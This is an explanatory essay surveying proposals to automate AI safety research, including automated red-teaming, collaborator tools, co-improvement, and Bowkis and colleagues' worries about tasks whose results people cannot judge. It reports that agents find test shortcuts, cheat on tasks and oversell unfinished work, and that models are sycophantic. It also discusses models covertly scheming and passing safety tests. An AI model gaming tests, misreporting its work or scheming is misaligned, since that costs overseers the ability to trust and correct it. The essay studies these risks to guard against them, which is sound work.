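Hobbhahn also wants safety methods that reliably improve with more computing power. More computing power has predictably improved the early training of language models, and Hobbhahn asks which safety method could turn $1 billion of computing into predictable gains. Writing better rules for a model's behaviour might help a lot once, but spending ten times as much on computing wouldn't make the rules ten times better. Red-teaming looks more promising because thousands of agents can attack a model in parallel, and developers can then train the model to resist the attacks that worked.

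### A $2.5 million test

Hobbhahn suggests setting up small organisations that each try to automate one safety idea, and gives a budget for one of them.

| Part of the budget | Amount |
|---|---|
| Staff | $1 million |
| Computing for experiments | $1.1 million |
| Computing for a final test of scale | $400,000 |

Most of the money goes on computing. The staff use the $1.1 million to develop the method, then run it at a series of increasing sizes. Each run costs about twice as much as the one before, up to about $200,000 for the largest. The whole series costs about $400,000.

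Suppose the organisation is automating red-teaming. After each run, it could train the model on the attacks the agents found and measure how often new attacks succeed. If every doubling of the budget cuts that rate by a fifth, the funder has good reason to pay for larger runs. If the rate stops falling after the $50,000 run, more money probably won't help. Hobbhahn would then shut the organisation down or let it try again with a similar budget.

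This is an unusually clear test for a research grant, because the funder learns what more money is likely to buy. But its value depends on the measure. If the agents keep finding new versions of the same attack, the model could seem to get steadily safer while other attacks work just as well as before. The organisation would need to test the model on a separate set of attacks, preferably from people who had not seen its methods.

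Readers of the post disagreed about whether such work belongs in a new organisation. One thought that researchers might do better to join an AI company's safety team, because the work needs the best models and a lot of computing power. Another, who was trying to raise money for such an organisation, replied that the main obstacle was building the software around the models, which could take more than two years, rather than getting access to them. They added that an outside organisation could work with many independent researchers, which AI companies are less likely to do.

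### Giving researchers their time back

Wen and colleagues, including Jan Leike, who heads alignment research at Anthropic, argue that if AI agents can solve well-specified problems, researchers can spend more time on the vaguer, riskier ideas that most need human judgement. They write that the field has "far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them".

Adding agents is also much easier than hiring researchers. The agents in this experiment cost about $22 an hour, including computing, and scored far higher than two researchers who had spent a week tuning existing methods. Wen and colleagues write that thousands of agents working in parallel could, in principle, do months of human research in hours. The agents could answer questions that are too expensive for people to investigate, such as how well an idea would work with a given amount of computing. They also record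 their failed experiments, which researchers rarely publish, so others needn't repeat them.

Handing whole tasks to AI saves time only if checking an agent's work is quicker than doing it. Wen and colleagues found that understanding and verifying the agents' ideas took far less time than coming up with such ideas themselves would have. But they also had to build the tests. They put a lot of effort into removing shortcuts, and the agents still found some that nobody on the team had predicted. So researchers will spend some of the time they save on designing better tests instead of on the vaguer problems.

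There are plenty of problems to hand over. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents work on ten failures that existing benchmarks could measure. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) suggests that running many cheap experiments might make up for agents' lack of "research taste", the sense of which ideas are likely to work.

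Anthropic also hopes that solving clear problems will help with vague ones. If its agents found a method that works generally for having weak models supervise stronger ones, that method could help train agents to judge work that has no score, such as how well someone has defined a project. That would make the case for automation much stronger, but it hasn't happened yet. The agents' method made no significant difference when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the systems it uses to train its products.

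### Spending AI labour on safety in general

In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith argues more broadly that research is only one of the jobs AI should do. He imagines a developer whose systems keep getting more capable, but who can only handle them safely up to a certain level of capability. Disaster becomes likely once the systems pass that limit. AI can help raise the limit, estimate where it is, or stop developers from crossing it.

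Alignment research raises the limit, and so does using AI to make the world's software harder to hack, since a rogue AI would then find it harder to copy itself onto other computers. AI forecasts could help people see danger coming, and forecasting is a good task to automate because predictions can eventually be checked against what happened. AI could also help companies or governments agree to slow down, for example by designing ways for each side to check that the other is keeping its promise.

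Carlsmith thinks this is urgent because of a feedback loop in capabilities research, where better AI helps build still better AI. People can try to create a second loop, in which each safe system helps them make a more capable one safe. If the first loop runs on AI labour and the second on human labour, the second will probably be too slow. Carlsmith describes rejecting AI labour now as "giving up pre-emptively on the most powerful tool in the toolbox", but adds that it is also the most dangerous tool.

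Carlsmith compares two routes to a safe superintelligence. People could do all the alignment research themselves, or they could first build an alignment MVP, an AI that can do this research safely and as well as the top human experts. A safe superintelligence could do that too, so building an alignment MVP can't be harder than building a safe superintelligence. If people could build a safe superintelligence alone, they could also build an alignment MVP and then have its help with the remaining research. And they might be able to build an alignment MVP even if they couldn't build a safe superintelligence alone.

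Building an AI to help with a task makes sense only if the task is hard to do alone, the AI would help a lot, and the AI is much easier to build than the task is to do. Carlsmith gives folding your laundry as an example where building an AI first isn't the quickest approach, but thinks alignment plausibly meets these conditions. Leike takes a similar view. Transformer reports him saying that it is a "much easier" challenge to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research, and that they trust to do it, than to align AI smarter than people.

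The best time to use AI in this way would be what Carlsmith calls the "sweet spot", when models are capable enough to improve safety radically but can't yet take power from people, given the precautions in place. Slowing capabilities research at that point would be especially valuable, because AI could do a huge amount of safety work in the extra time. But Carlsmith isn't sure that the sweet spot will exist or last long enough to be useful.

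It may also be hard to tell when models are ready. The researchers Transformer asked knew of no public benchmark that tests whether a model is aligned enough to do safety research independently. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, nevertheless told the site that "you don't have better options" if progress speeds up.

### Could this speed up AI itself?

One reader of Hobbhahn's post feared that automating safety research could make things worse. If people get very good at automating empirical work but not the theory behind it, they could set off recursive self-improvement, in which AI keeps building better AI, before anyone has a theory of alignment that would hold for a superintelligence. The reader thought automated interpretability was especially likely to cause this but didn't explain how. A better understanding of how models work could plausibly help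 people build more capable ones.

Carlsmith answers that companies already spend so much on capabilities research that safety researchers would add little to it. Safety researchers can also focus on using AI labour well when it becomes available, without trying to make it available sooner. This part of his answer has become more convincing since 2025. By April 2026 Anthropic was writing that leading models were contributing to the development of their successors, so safety researchers could no longer prevent that by holding back.

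The worry about theory is harder to answer. Carlsmith agrees that building a safe superintelligence will take conceptual progress, but is cautiously optimistic that an alignment MVP won't need much conceptual work that people can't test. People could probably automate physics research without first making great progress in physics, and alignment might be similar. Automated experiments could also help people learn to judge conceptual work. For example, researchers could hide subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test which kinds of AI assistance help those people spot them.

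That is a reasonable plan, but the agents in Wen et al. and Chen et al. worked on problems where results could be scored, so we can't tell from their success whether AI will get good at the theory in time.

The risk also depends on what people automate. A tool that writes tests for sycophancy does little to make AI more capable. An agent that is good at inventing training methods is riskier, because someone could switch it to capabilities research the same day by giving it a different score to raise.

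## The case for tools that leave researchers in charge

One way to limit that risk is to build AI that is useful mainly when a safety researcher uses it. Abram Demski gave the fullest early statement of this idea in *LLMs for Alignment Research* (2024).

Demski works on the mathematical and philosophical side of alignment. Much of this work is turning ideas in ordinary language into precise mathematics, which is a bit like turning a description of a program into code. Yet chatbots helped Demski only with the code. Demski could keep pointing out faults in a chatbot's code until the program ran, which was sometimes faster than writing it alone. In discussions of alignment theory, Claude enthusiastically agreed with whatever Demski said and summarised it back. When it tried to reason, it usually got things wrong.

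Models like this speed up capabilities research more than safety research. Demski wanted developers to reverse that as a safety measure in itself, both in the models they sell to the public and in those they use internally.

### Servants and collaborators

Demski thinks companies mostly train models to be servants that take a request and deliver a finished answer. Talking to one can feel like dealing with a nervous intern who rushes off to write a report before you have finished explaining what you want. When Demski's brother told Bing's chatbot that he was thinking of making a role-playing game, it replied with a reasonable list of things to consider. He already had a specific idea and had pressed enter too soon, so the general advice was no use to him. A collaborator would have asked what kind of game he had in mind.

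When a researcher asks for a test of sycophancy, a servant writes one, but a collaborator first asks whether the researcher is worried that the model agrees with false statements or that it praises bad work, because these need different tests.

Demski gives three reasons why developers tend to build servants. Autonomy is often easier to train. To make a model that produces whole pictures, you only need a collection of finished pictures, while a model that helps an artist change part of a picture may need more complex data, which is harder to get. Autonomy is also easier to imagine, since you push a button and get what you asked for, whereas designing a good collaborator may require detailed knowledge of how experts work. And autonomy appeals to the people who control budgets. The brother worked as a programmer, and his boss couldn't wait for a button that would produce the code, but the brother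 used AI on real code and could see why a button wouldn't be enough.

The last reason applies to safety researchers too. They can choose their own tools, but they depend on models that companies build for much bigger customers.

Demski also has a broader reason for preferring collaborators. Demski is drawn to the idea that an aligned AI makes people better able to act for themselves, as Wikipedia does and addictive social media doesn't. Demski concedes that this is less precise than the usual picture, in which an aligned AI learns human values and acts on them, but sees fewer ways for it to go wrong.

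### Accelerating what?

Demski's sharpest criticism is of OpenAI's 2023 plan to build an automated alignment researcher and have it do the remaining alignment work. Demski argues that if your main approach is to use AI to speed up that work, you still haven't said what the work is, and compares this to "solving for X in the equation 'use AI to accelerate X'".

This objection is strong against a plan that contains nothing else, but weaker against most of the automated research that people have done since. Wen and colleagues, for example, gave their agents a definite problem that people already had reasons to care about. The objection becomes strong again if AI also chooses the problems, as Carlsmith's alignment MVP could. People would then need some idea of their own about what good alignment research looks like to tell whether the AI had chosen well.

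### Engineers and researchers in pairs

Demski's remedy is to pair engineers who work on generative AI with safety researchers who have their own approach to safety, other than building AI tools. The engineers build tools to speed up that approach, and the researchers try them out and report what goes wrong. A pair could be two people, two teams or two organisations. The work might eventually produce an assistant for many safety researchers, which they would maintain together like a wiki. They would teach it facts about the field and how to hold a useful research conversation.

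This takes a lot of feedback from experts, and the usual thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons carry too little information. Demski sketched a better tool. Suppose a researcher asks for papers on a narrow topic and the assistant invents one. The researcher would then:

1. Highlight the invented reference.
2. Pick one of several corrections that the AI suggests, or type one, such as "This paper doesn't exist."
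3. Pick or write a new rule for the assistant's constitution, the list of principles it follows, to prevent the same fault in future. The rule might be "Only cite papers you have found by searching."
4. Read some examples of how the assistant would behave under the new rule. It might now refuse to mention famous papers that it knows perfectly well.
5. Rewrite the rule until the examples look right, and save it.

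The preview is there because training can have unintended side effects. As Demski understood it, Anthropic had wanted Claude to know basic facts about itself, including that Anthropic had trained it with a technique called Constitutional AI. In Demski's conversations, Claude then proposed Constitutional AI as the solution to almost any alignment problem. It once argued passionately for understanding neural networks "weight by weight" over more theoretical approaches. A research assistant that nudged every user towards its maker's favourite methods could harm a small field.

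Cost was an obstacle in 2024. Individuals and small groups could afford to retrain models of around 8 billion parameters, but Demski's impression was that only models above about 40 billion integrated new knowledge sensibly with their other knowledge.

Researchers can now make corrections last more easily by writing them in a file of standing instructions for the assistant. In *Collaborating with Humans on Research Code*, a blog post in Claude's voice, a researcher called Clément updates such a file whenever something goes wrong. He once disliked how Claude handled the wait for other agents to finish, so Claude drafted a clearer rule, which became a new section of the file. This method covers the first half of Demski's procedure but lacks the preview, so Clément discovers a rule's side effects only when they happen.

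### What later models have changed

Demski's complaints were mostly about versions of Claude before Claude 3, which was new at the time and seemed somewhat better. Some of the complaints are now out of date.

In *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, an online discussion that began in March 2026, a researcher described doing theoretical safety work with a colleague, David Lorell, and trying AI on it at least once a day. Claude Code had recently begun to speed up their programming dramatically, after years in which AI had made little difference to the kind of code they write. It could quickly write simple experiments that mostly tested what they had asked for, but they thought its taste was mediocre and wouldn't have let it run unsupervised. Models were also good at finding known facts relevant to a problem, and could sometimes combine a few into a dense but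 conceptually simple proof. In 2024, Demski found that most of the references chatbots gave for a niche topic were made up.

The main complaint had held up better. The researcher still found models "almost always useless" for anything new, because they strung together relevant-sounding words that made no sense. When someone asked later in the year whether Claude Fable or GPT-5.6 Sol had changed this, the researcher said that both were better at what earlier models already did fairly well, and that it was too soon to judge the rest.

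By early 2025, Demski was taking longer to find the flaws in AI-written proofs, and worried that models were learning to write convincing proofs faster than correct ones. AI has since become much better at proving theorems, and proof assistants can catch false steps, but Demski most wanted help with the definitions.

Demski had also suggested that models help beginners more than experts, and wondered if being a worse programmer than safety researcher explained the whole contrast. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) complicates the suggestion about beginners. In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. Work per instruction doesn't measure how much people gain compared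 with working alone, so beginners may still gain more. But the finding suggests that an expert's knowledge remains useful when AI writes most of the code.

### Cyborgs

A year before Demski's essay, Nicholas Kees and a researcher known as Janus proposed a more radical kind of collaboration, with base models, in *Cyborgism* (2023). These models are trained to predict text but have not had the further training that makes a chatbot. A base model continues whatever text you give it. It has no goal, drifts off the subject in long documents, has no information about the current date, and may write something completely different if you run it again.

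Developers regard these as faults and try to fix them. Kees and Janus thought that fixing them would supply the missing pieces of a dangerous autonomous agent. They wanted safety researchers to leave the model as it was and provide the goals and the sense of reality themselves. They called a person and a model thinking together a "cyborg", with the person as "the only one steering". The faults can even be useful. If a model's ideas vary wildly, most will be bad, but a researcher looking for one good idea can discard the rest.

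Their main example of a tool was Loom, which Janus built for GPT-3. Loom shows several possible continuations of a text at once. The user picks one, perhaps changes a few words, and asks for more continuations from there, usually after no more than a paragraph. The abandoned versions stay in a branching tree, so the user can return to any of them. Janus typically looked at fewer than five continuations before choosing, but sometimes as many as 100. The largest tree ran to about 10,000 pages. Janus used Loom to explore new concepts, to criticise ideas in conversation with simulated alignment researchers, and to generate imaginary comment sections for draft posts.

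The person is probably not the only one steering. Someone who chooses among five continuations can only go where one of the five leads. Janus reported being able to steer the text anywhere without writing a word, but also described this control as mysterious, and the text contained much more than Janus seemed to have put into it. In one case the model produced an operating manual that Janus hadn't planned, for an imaginary version of Loom, before the real one existed.

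The results were modest too. Janus wrote that GPT-3 had not been "massively directly helpful" for alignment research, because it was too weak. But after months of close use, Janus understood how language models behave and noticed odd behaviour that other people had missed. This indirect benefit is of some use to a safety researcher, but it comes from studying a model closely, which doesn't require using the model as a research partner.

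Kees and Janus acknowledged that their proposal might not help. They also warned that it might turn into the research they wanted to avoid, because making a tool more useful often means letting it do more by itself. They compared this to building a missile, where you can improve its shape and the way you aim it, but at some point the easiest way to hit the target is to let the missile steer itself. Similarly, a tool that records how researchers steer a model also collects the data for training a model to do the steering.

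Much of this has now happened, though not because of cyborgism. Developers have since fixed the faults that Kees and Janus wanted to leave alone, and the agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment could pursue a goal for two days. Refusing to build agents no longer prevents them from existing. Safety researchers can still choose tools that offer options over tools that deliver results, but they now have to justify that choice by the quality of the research it produces.

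### Co-improvement

Weston and Foerster (2025), both researchers at Meta, argue in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* that building AI to do research with people is both faster and safer than building AI that improves itself. Their argument covers AI research as a whole, including safety. Foerster had earlier helped create The AI Scientist, a system meant to automate research from start to finish. He and Weston contrast such systems, which produce papers faster, with their own aim of producing better research.

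People and AI would work together at every stage of research, from choosing problems and designing benchmarks and experiments to running them and studying the errors. They would also develop a model's values together and test the result as they would any other method. Weston and Foerster don't expect general progress alone to produce good collaborators. Models became good at coding because developers worked hard on it, so Weston and Foerster want benchmarks that measure how well a model collaborates on research, and training data to improve it.

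Supporters of these tools expect them to speed up research, based on the field's history. Big advances have often combined new data with a new method, as when the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures and the neural network AlexNet changed computer vision. People found these combinations only after much effort and many dead ends, so a strong AI partner should help them find the next one sooner. Supporters also consider this approach safer because people who take part at every step have more chances to notice a problem and change direction. A system left to "solve AI" alone could pursue a version of that goal that leaves out what people need.

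The safety argument is stronger than the speed argument. The history gives good reason to think that AI can speed up human research, but whether working together is faster than full automation depends on whether people speed up AI's research. Weston and Foerster argue that they do, because AI isn't yet mature enough to work alone and people and AI are good at different things. Both claims were reasonable in 2025, but the two also expect AI eventually to far surpass people at every task, and the speed argument gets weaker as that happens. Li and colleagues, including Weston, found that detailed human direction still improved an agent's benchmarks in 2026, but they expect this to change as models get more powerful.

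According to Weston and Foerster, even a successful collaboration would end in a superintelligence that can improve itself. They want people to remain necessary to every kind of decision after that, but don't explain what would keep people necessary. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called co-improvement "a sensible goal which may be hard to achieve" in *Import AI 437* (2025).

Some of the practical work has started. Li and colleagues used simulated humans to train agents to interact better with people. They also trained models to write more clearly, scoring the text against criteria that matched experts' judgements. Clear writing matters because a researcher can't steer an agent whose reports are hard to follow.

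A team also has to decide how often the researcher should step in. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes a research system with several settings between full automation and approval of every step. One setting pauses at three checkpoints: choosing the literature, designing the experiment and reviewing the final quality. Another brings the researcher in at six decisions, including forming the hypothesis and drafting the paper. The reasoning is that constant approval uses up the time automation saves, while full automation lowers quality at the points where expert judgement matters most. If that is right, a researcher can stay in charge without watching most of the work, as long as someone has correctly identified which decisions matter.

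### Do the people building tools know what would help?

John Wentworth, an alignment theorist, thought in 2023 that AI tools could help alignment research a good deal, but that most of the people planning to build them had almost no experience of the hard problems. Some even seemed to him to be building tools to avoid working on those problems.

Wentworth compares people who build tools for AI safety researchers without having done the research themselves to founders who want to sell software to biologists but have never worked in a lab. He guesses that this lack of experience makes the founders about ten times less likely to build something really useful, even if they interview and observe plenty of biologists. They will tend to speed up something that wasn't holding the biologists back.

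In one of Wentworth's own examples, programming an experiment took hours or days, while working out which experiment would be useful took weeks or months. If the thinking takes 20 working days and the programming takes two, a tool that did all the programming instantly would shorten the project by about 9%. A theorem prover has a similar limitation for Wentworth, whose main difficulty is finding the right mathematical definition of an idea. The prover may show that a definition doesn't lead to the desired result, but not how close the definition came.

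Wentworth advises tool builders to do alignment research for a while first, or to find a co-founder who has, and to start by making one person or a handful of people much more productive. Wentworth would begin with what good researchers keep track of in their heads, such as a concrete example for testing each step of an argument, or which constraints on a solution matter most. Displaying these on a screen would free the researcher's memory and make the thinking easier to share.

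One tool builder mostly agreed, and said he had already spent six months doing alignment research for this reason. He planned to keep doing research while building tools, so that the tools would always have at least one user, himself. Another reader thought that inexperience cut the chance of success by 30–80% rather than 90%, since many of the most useful research tools, such as Google Scholar, serve every field. The same reader doubted that any single product had ever tripled a researcher's output, and suggested testing this by asking researchers whether they would rather work nine hours without the tool or three hours with it.

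Demski's pairing of engineers with researchers answers much of Wentworth's objection, because each engineer works with someone who has a real research problem, but only if the researcher is closely involved. Wentworth thinks an adviser who drops in occasionally is a poor substitute for a co-founder, and in 2023 he counted at most a few dozen people with more than a couple of years' experience of the central problems. Correcting an assistant takes these people's time away from those problems.

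Even with better tools, a researcher's pace limits the whole project as long as the most important thinking passes through that person. Wentworth thought tools could plausibly double research speed and, on an optimistic view, might increase it five to ten times. That would be a big improvement, but far less than Wen and colleagues hope for, which is that thousands of agents could do months of work in hours.

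### Would capabilities researchers gain just as much?

In the comments on Demski's essay, one reader pointed out that people who plan data centres or study reinforcement learning would also like an AI that can collaborate on complex topics. The reader added that the people building alignment assistants didn't plan to leave them to work unsupervised, and mostly wanted something that could quickly implement an experiment from a description. In the reader's view, both they and Demski were therefore proposing to build generally useful AI and hoping that "the good guys" would use it first.

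Demski agreed about what to build but still thought automation was the wrong goal to state. The main part of the proposal was to train existing models on feedback from safety researchers, which would make them better at helping with safety research in particular. The project would also check that this remained true. Better feedback tools could help in any field, but Demski thought they would only slightly worsen the problem companies already have of deciding when a model should refuse to help. Demski found connecting models to proof assistants more worrying and accepted that the reader's description fitted it.

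Another reader raised a harder problem, that a collaborative assistant could speed up capabilities research as well as safety research. If it doubled everyone's output, and ten people worked on capabilities for each one working on safety, the ratio would stay at ten to one, but dangerous systems would arrive sooner and people would have less time to prepare. Demski shared this worry and replied that the assistant therefore had to help safety research in particular.

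Whether that is possible probably depends on the kind of safety research. An assistant that has learned to criticise definitions of "corrigibility", roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it, is of little use to someone trying to make training cheaper. But as another commenter noted, many safety researchers spend much of their time on fairly normal machine learning and mathematics, and an assistant that is good at those will also help people who don't work on safety.

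Kees and Janus considered this the weakest point of their plan. They suggested avoiding public demonstrations and making tools that don't work straight out of the box, but expected these barriers to fail once a tool became useful enough. In that case, they were prepared to keep the tool secret or shut the project down. Demski's plan offers something easier to test, since a developer could give the same assistant to safety and capabilities researchers and measure how much time each group saves.

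## The case for holding back tasks whose results people cannot judge

Keeping a researcher in charge helps only if the researcher can tell good work from bad. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people can't do this reliably in some of the most important parts of safety research, and that handing those parts to AI could lead a developer to release a dangerous model, sincerely believing it is safe. They don't assume that the AI is sabotaging the work.

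### How a mistake could survive every check

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps make the next one safe. Agents of the current generation work with people to find out whether the next model is scheming, which here means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal. If the risk looks low enough, the developer releases the new model and uses it to help with the safety research on the generation after that. People do less of the research with each generation.

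This plan could fail because the first agents are already scheming. It could also fail because nobody finds a way to make the next model safe, but then the developer at least knows there is a problem. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside to look at a failure that nobody would notice. Their argument goes like this:

1. Before each release, someone has to make an overall safety assessment, which in this plan is an estimate of the probability that the new model is scheming.
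2. The estimate depends on hard-to-supervise tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed.
3. People doing these tasks will make mistakes that other people don't notice, and so will agents that learned from people's judgements.
4. Such mistakes will probably be harder to find in AI-made research than in human research.
5. A developer may act on a wrong estimate before experience shows that it was wrong.

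They conclude that agents must do these tasks well the first time, and that nobody yet knows how to train them to do so. The obvious precaution is to leave the tasks to people until somebody does. But people also make mistakes that go unnoticed, so the case for holding the tasks back depends heavily on the fourth step.

Even tasks that look mechanical can require hard judgements. An agent that red-teams a model has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build a scenario, how to interpret an ambiguous transcript and what to report. If it leaves out a dozen conversations because they seem unclear, the person who later writes the safety assessment won't know there was anything to judge. Someone also has to decide which research projects are worth pursuing and whether together they cover enough of the problem.

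Measurement can replace some of this judgment. A reader of Bowkis and colleagues' online summary, who works on verifying AI that controls physical machines, suggested listing the situations that matter and measuring how many the tests cover. The reader conceded that this doesn't show whether a test is relevant to alignment, and doesn't help combine evidence.

The fifth step is about how science corrects itself. In the 19th century most physicists believed, without good evidence, that light travelled through a medium called the aether. They gave the idea up after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. Fields in which hypotheses are harder to test, such as psychology, correct themselves less reliably. Belief in the aether did no harm, but a developer who wrongly trusts a very capable model may have less time to discover the mistake than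 the 18 years between those experiments and Einstein's theory.

Griffin, of the AI Security Institute, compares alignment with capabilities research in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*. A company that wants an AI to make money can first let it trade with pretend money, then with real money, and then let it try to raise the company's value by any legal means. Each step is riskier but gives more direct feedback, and even a reckless company could probably learn from a few failures at the last step. But nobody can learn about alignment by releasing a misaligned superintelligence and correcting it afterwards. Asking people whether alignment research looks good is safe, but their answers may have little to do with whether it works. Automated capabilities research could therefore get ahead of automated alignment research even if alignment is solvable.

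How serious this is depends partly on how much each model differs from the last. One reader of Griffin's note found it reassuring that models have improved through small, frequent releases. People can learn from experience and correct some mistakes in time, as they did with GPT-4o's flattery. The fifth step is much more convincing for a model that behaves well until it can do irreversible damage.

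### Why the mistakes could be harder to find

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons for the fourth step. The first is that developers train agents to produce work that people approve of. Suppose an agent makes 100 kinds of mistake, reviewers can spot 90 of them, and training removes those 90. The agent's work is now much better, but reviewers can't see the ten kinds that remain, so a review that finds no mistakes is no longer much evidence that the work is sound. Human researchers want approval too, but nobody has optimised them for it to the same extent.

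Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't make. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model being tested. This is easy to fix, but a reviewer used to human work might not think to look for it. Models can also identify a text's author from subtle clues, so wording that looks ordinary to a person could reveal a test.

A thousand copies of one AI model may all make the same mistake, because they share the same weights and so probably the same blind spots. Two human labs often have different habits, so one may catch what the other missed. Having another company's model check the AI's work should help, though the two models will have learned from much of the same text.

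The amount of research is itself a problem. Agents can write far more papers than people can, so there will be more mistakes in total and more ways for papers to depend on each other. Reviewers who have to hurry will miss more of the mistakes.

Lastly, the argument that a superintelligence is safe might use concepts that people can't understand, in which case reviewers couldn't find a mistake in it however much time they had.

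A single mistake could also affect many studies. People designed the score that Wen and colleagues' agents tried to raise. If agents start designing scores too, and nobody notices a flaw in one, all the research that tries to raise that score will inherit the flaw.

The first reason seems the strongest, because it follows from the way developers train models. The last reason applies only to AI much more capable than today's. Agents already cheat on some tasks and oversell unfinished work, but Bowkis and colleagues say many of these errors are still fairly easy to catch. They don't measure whether people find AI's mistakes harder to spot than human ones, so the fourth step remains a prediction. *Preparing for Automated Alignment*, an essay with similar worries, adds that the handover might go well at first and make people complacent.

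Anthropic used this argument in August 2026 to explain why its sycophancy agents were comparatively safe. A benchmark determines whether their methods work, so a person's poor judgment can't let a mistake through. This is a reasonable defence of letting agents search for methods, but people still had to choose the benchmarks and interpret the scores.

### Ten papers that agree

People can reach the wrong conclusion even if every paper they rely on is correct. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model isn't scheming. The papers might all assume the persona selection model, roughly the theory that a chatbot's behaviour comes from a character that training selected from the many it could play. The invented numbers below show how much a shared assumption can matter.

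Suppose that before reading the papers, you think the new model is as likely to be scheming as not. Each paper reports one test. A model that isn't scheming always passes, and a scheming model passes half the time. The new model passes all ten tests. If the tests are independent, a scheming model had only a (1/2)¹⁰ chance of doing this, or 1 in 1,024. The chance that the new model is scheming is therefore

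(1/1,024) ÷ (1/1,024 + 1) ≈ 0.1%.

Now suppose that the tests work only if the persona theory is true, and that there is a 10% chance it is false. If it is false, a scheming model passes every test. The chance that a scheming model passes all ten is then

(0.1 × 1) + (0.9 × 1/1,024) ≈ 0.101,

and the chance that the new model is scheming is 0.101 ÷ (0.101 + 1), or about 9.2%. The risk is more than 90 times higher than it seemed, although the test results are the same and nobody has reported anything false.

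| Tests the model has passed | Chance that it is scheming |
|---|---|
| None yet | 50% |
| Ten independent tests | 0.1% |
| Ten tests that depend on the theory | 9.2% |
| Twenty tests that depend on the theory | 9.1% |
| Ten tests that depend on the theory and one that doesn't | 4.8% |

Ten more tests of the same kind barely reduce the risk, while one test that doesn't rely on the theory cuts it nearly in half. A developer with thousands of agents could easily produce the ten extra tests and mistakenly feel much safer.

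The calculation is easy once you have the figure of 10%, but it is hard to notice the shared assumption and judge how likely it is to be false. Some connections between papers are obvious, as when two use the same interpretability technique. Others come from the agents' training or from biases that the reviewers share. A group of papers can be connected even when no two of them are. Connections can also appear suddenly. If a new model learned to influence its own training, all the papers that had assumed it couldn't would become unreliable at once.

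Basing an assessment on a few key papers would be simpler, but if an agent chooses the papers, people have to trust its judgement about which ones matter. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing Bayesian belief networks from safety engineering. These networks map how pieces of evidence depend on each other, but they can include only connections that somebody has thought of.

Another reader of Bowkis and colleagues' summary compared the problem to how banks priced bundles of loans before the 2008 financial crisis. Analysts had estimated how likely loans were to fail together using data from a period when house prices only rose. Better calculations probably wouldn't have helped, because nobody involved had a reason to question where the data came from.

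A different reader thought people would be more cautious than the argument suggests. People would know that some AI-made research is bad, even if they couldn't tell which, and would give all of it less weight. Millions of AI-made papers might then change their minds only as much as thousands of human-made ones would. The main problem would be wasted effort, and false confidence would be a smaller one.

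This is plausible but may not be enough. Suppose you are suspicious of the ten tests above and assume a scheming model would pass each one three times in four. After ten passes you would estimate the risk at 5.3%, not far from the true 9.2%. After twenty you would estimate it at 0.3%, while the true figure would still be about 9%. If you give each paper a little less weight, enough papers will still make you overconfident, so you would have to limit how far all of them together could change your mind.

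### Two unfinished remedies

Training agents on human approval won't solve the problem, because people approve of work that is wrong. Bowkis and colleagues see two other possibilities.

One approach is generalisation, which means training an agent on easier tasks and relying on its skill to carry over to harder ones. Suppose you want an agent to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. You could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, since you can check its predictions. To predict well, it would probably have to learn a lot about what makes models behave honestly, but only as those tests measure honesty. If the tests miss some kinds of dishonesty, the agent's experiments may miss them too, and you can't find this out by marking the experiments because you don't know how to mark them.

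Some people expect agents to develop good judgement in general if developers train them on more and more tasks with checkable answers. Models have become good at writing, for example, which doesn't have checkable answers. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people are good judges of writing, so developers could train models on human feedback. Training on human feedback doesn't work for tasks that people judge badly.

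To rely on generalisation, researchers would need a theory that predicts when a skill will carry over, or a better way to judge the harder task. Agents might also perform differently in real use than in training, but Bowkis and colleagues worry less about this because developers can keep training them on the work they do there.

The other remedy is scalable oversight, a group of methods that help people judge work beyond their ability. The simplest methods are choosing and training the judges carefully, or making agents point out their most important decisions. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that these will be enough. More ambitious methods break a large question into smaller ones that people can answer, then combine the answers. In debate, for example, two AIs argue against each other until a person can settle the question by judging a single point.

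Some of the smaller questions may still be too hard to judge. Experts could easily disagree about how well the results of an experiment on a deliberately flawed model apply to the new one, even though that is a smaller question than whether the new model is scheming. If the judge gets it wrong, any safety assessment that relies on the experiment could be wrong as well. Breaking up the question still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

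Combining the answers is also difficult. Debate was designed for arguments in which each step follows logically from others, so one bad step is enough to refute the conclusion. A safety assessment combines many probabilities that depend on each other. In the example above, you could check all ten papers, correctly find nothing wrong, and still conclude that the risk was 0.1%.

### Can experiments teach people to judge?

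Carlsmith considered the same problem a year earlier and was more hopeful. Carlsmith compares judging research to a detective judging an alibi. A detailed and consistent story is good evidence partly because most people couldn't make one up, so the same detail would prove very little if the story came from a superintelligence. People can therefore judge a piece of work or the process that produced it, and Carlsmith thinks automated experiments could make them better at both.

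Researchers need questions with known answers to test how well people judge work. They could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can reproduce those results with the model's help. They could have one AI argue for a true answer and another for a false one, and test which debate rules most often lead an uninformed judge to the truth. They could also build a simulated civilisation, have people and AIs predict its future, then run the simulation forward to check their predictions.

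Judging the process mostly means predicting how an AI will do on work that people can't mark. Suppose people can mark physics problems at difficulty levels one and two but not at level three. They can train an AI on level one, test it on level two, and use the result as evidence about level three. Agents could run huge numbers of such experiments, and Carlsmith thinks people are fairly good at judging empirical work like this. People also only need to judge the research of an alignment MVP, which should be much easier to judge than a superintelligence's.

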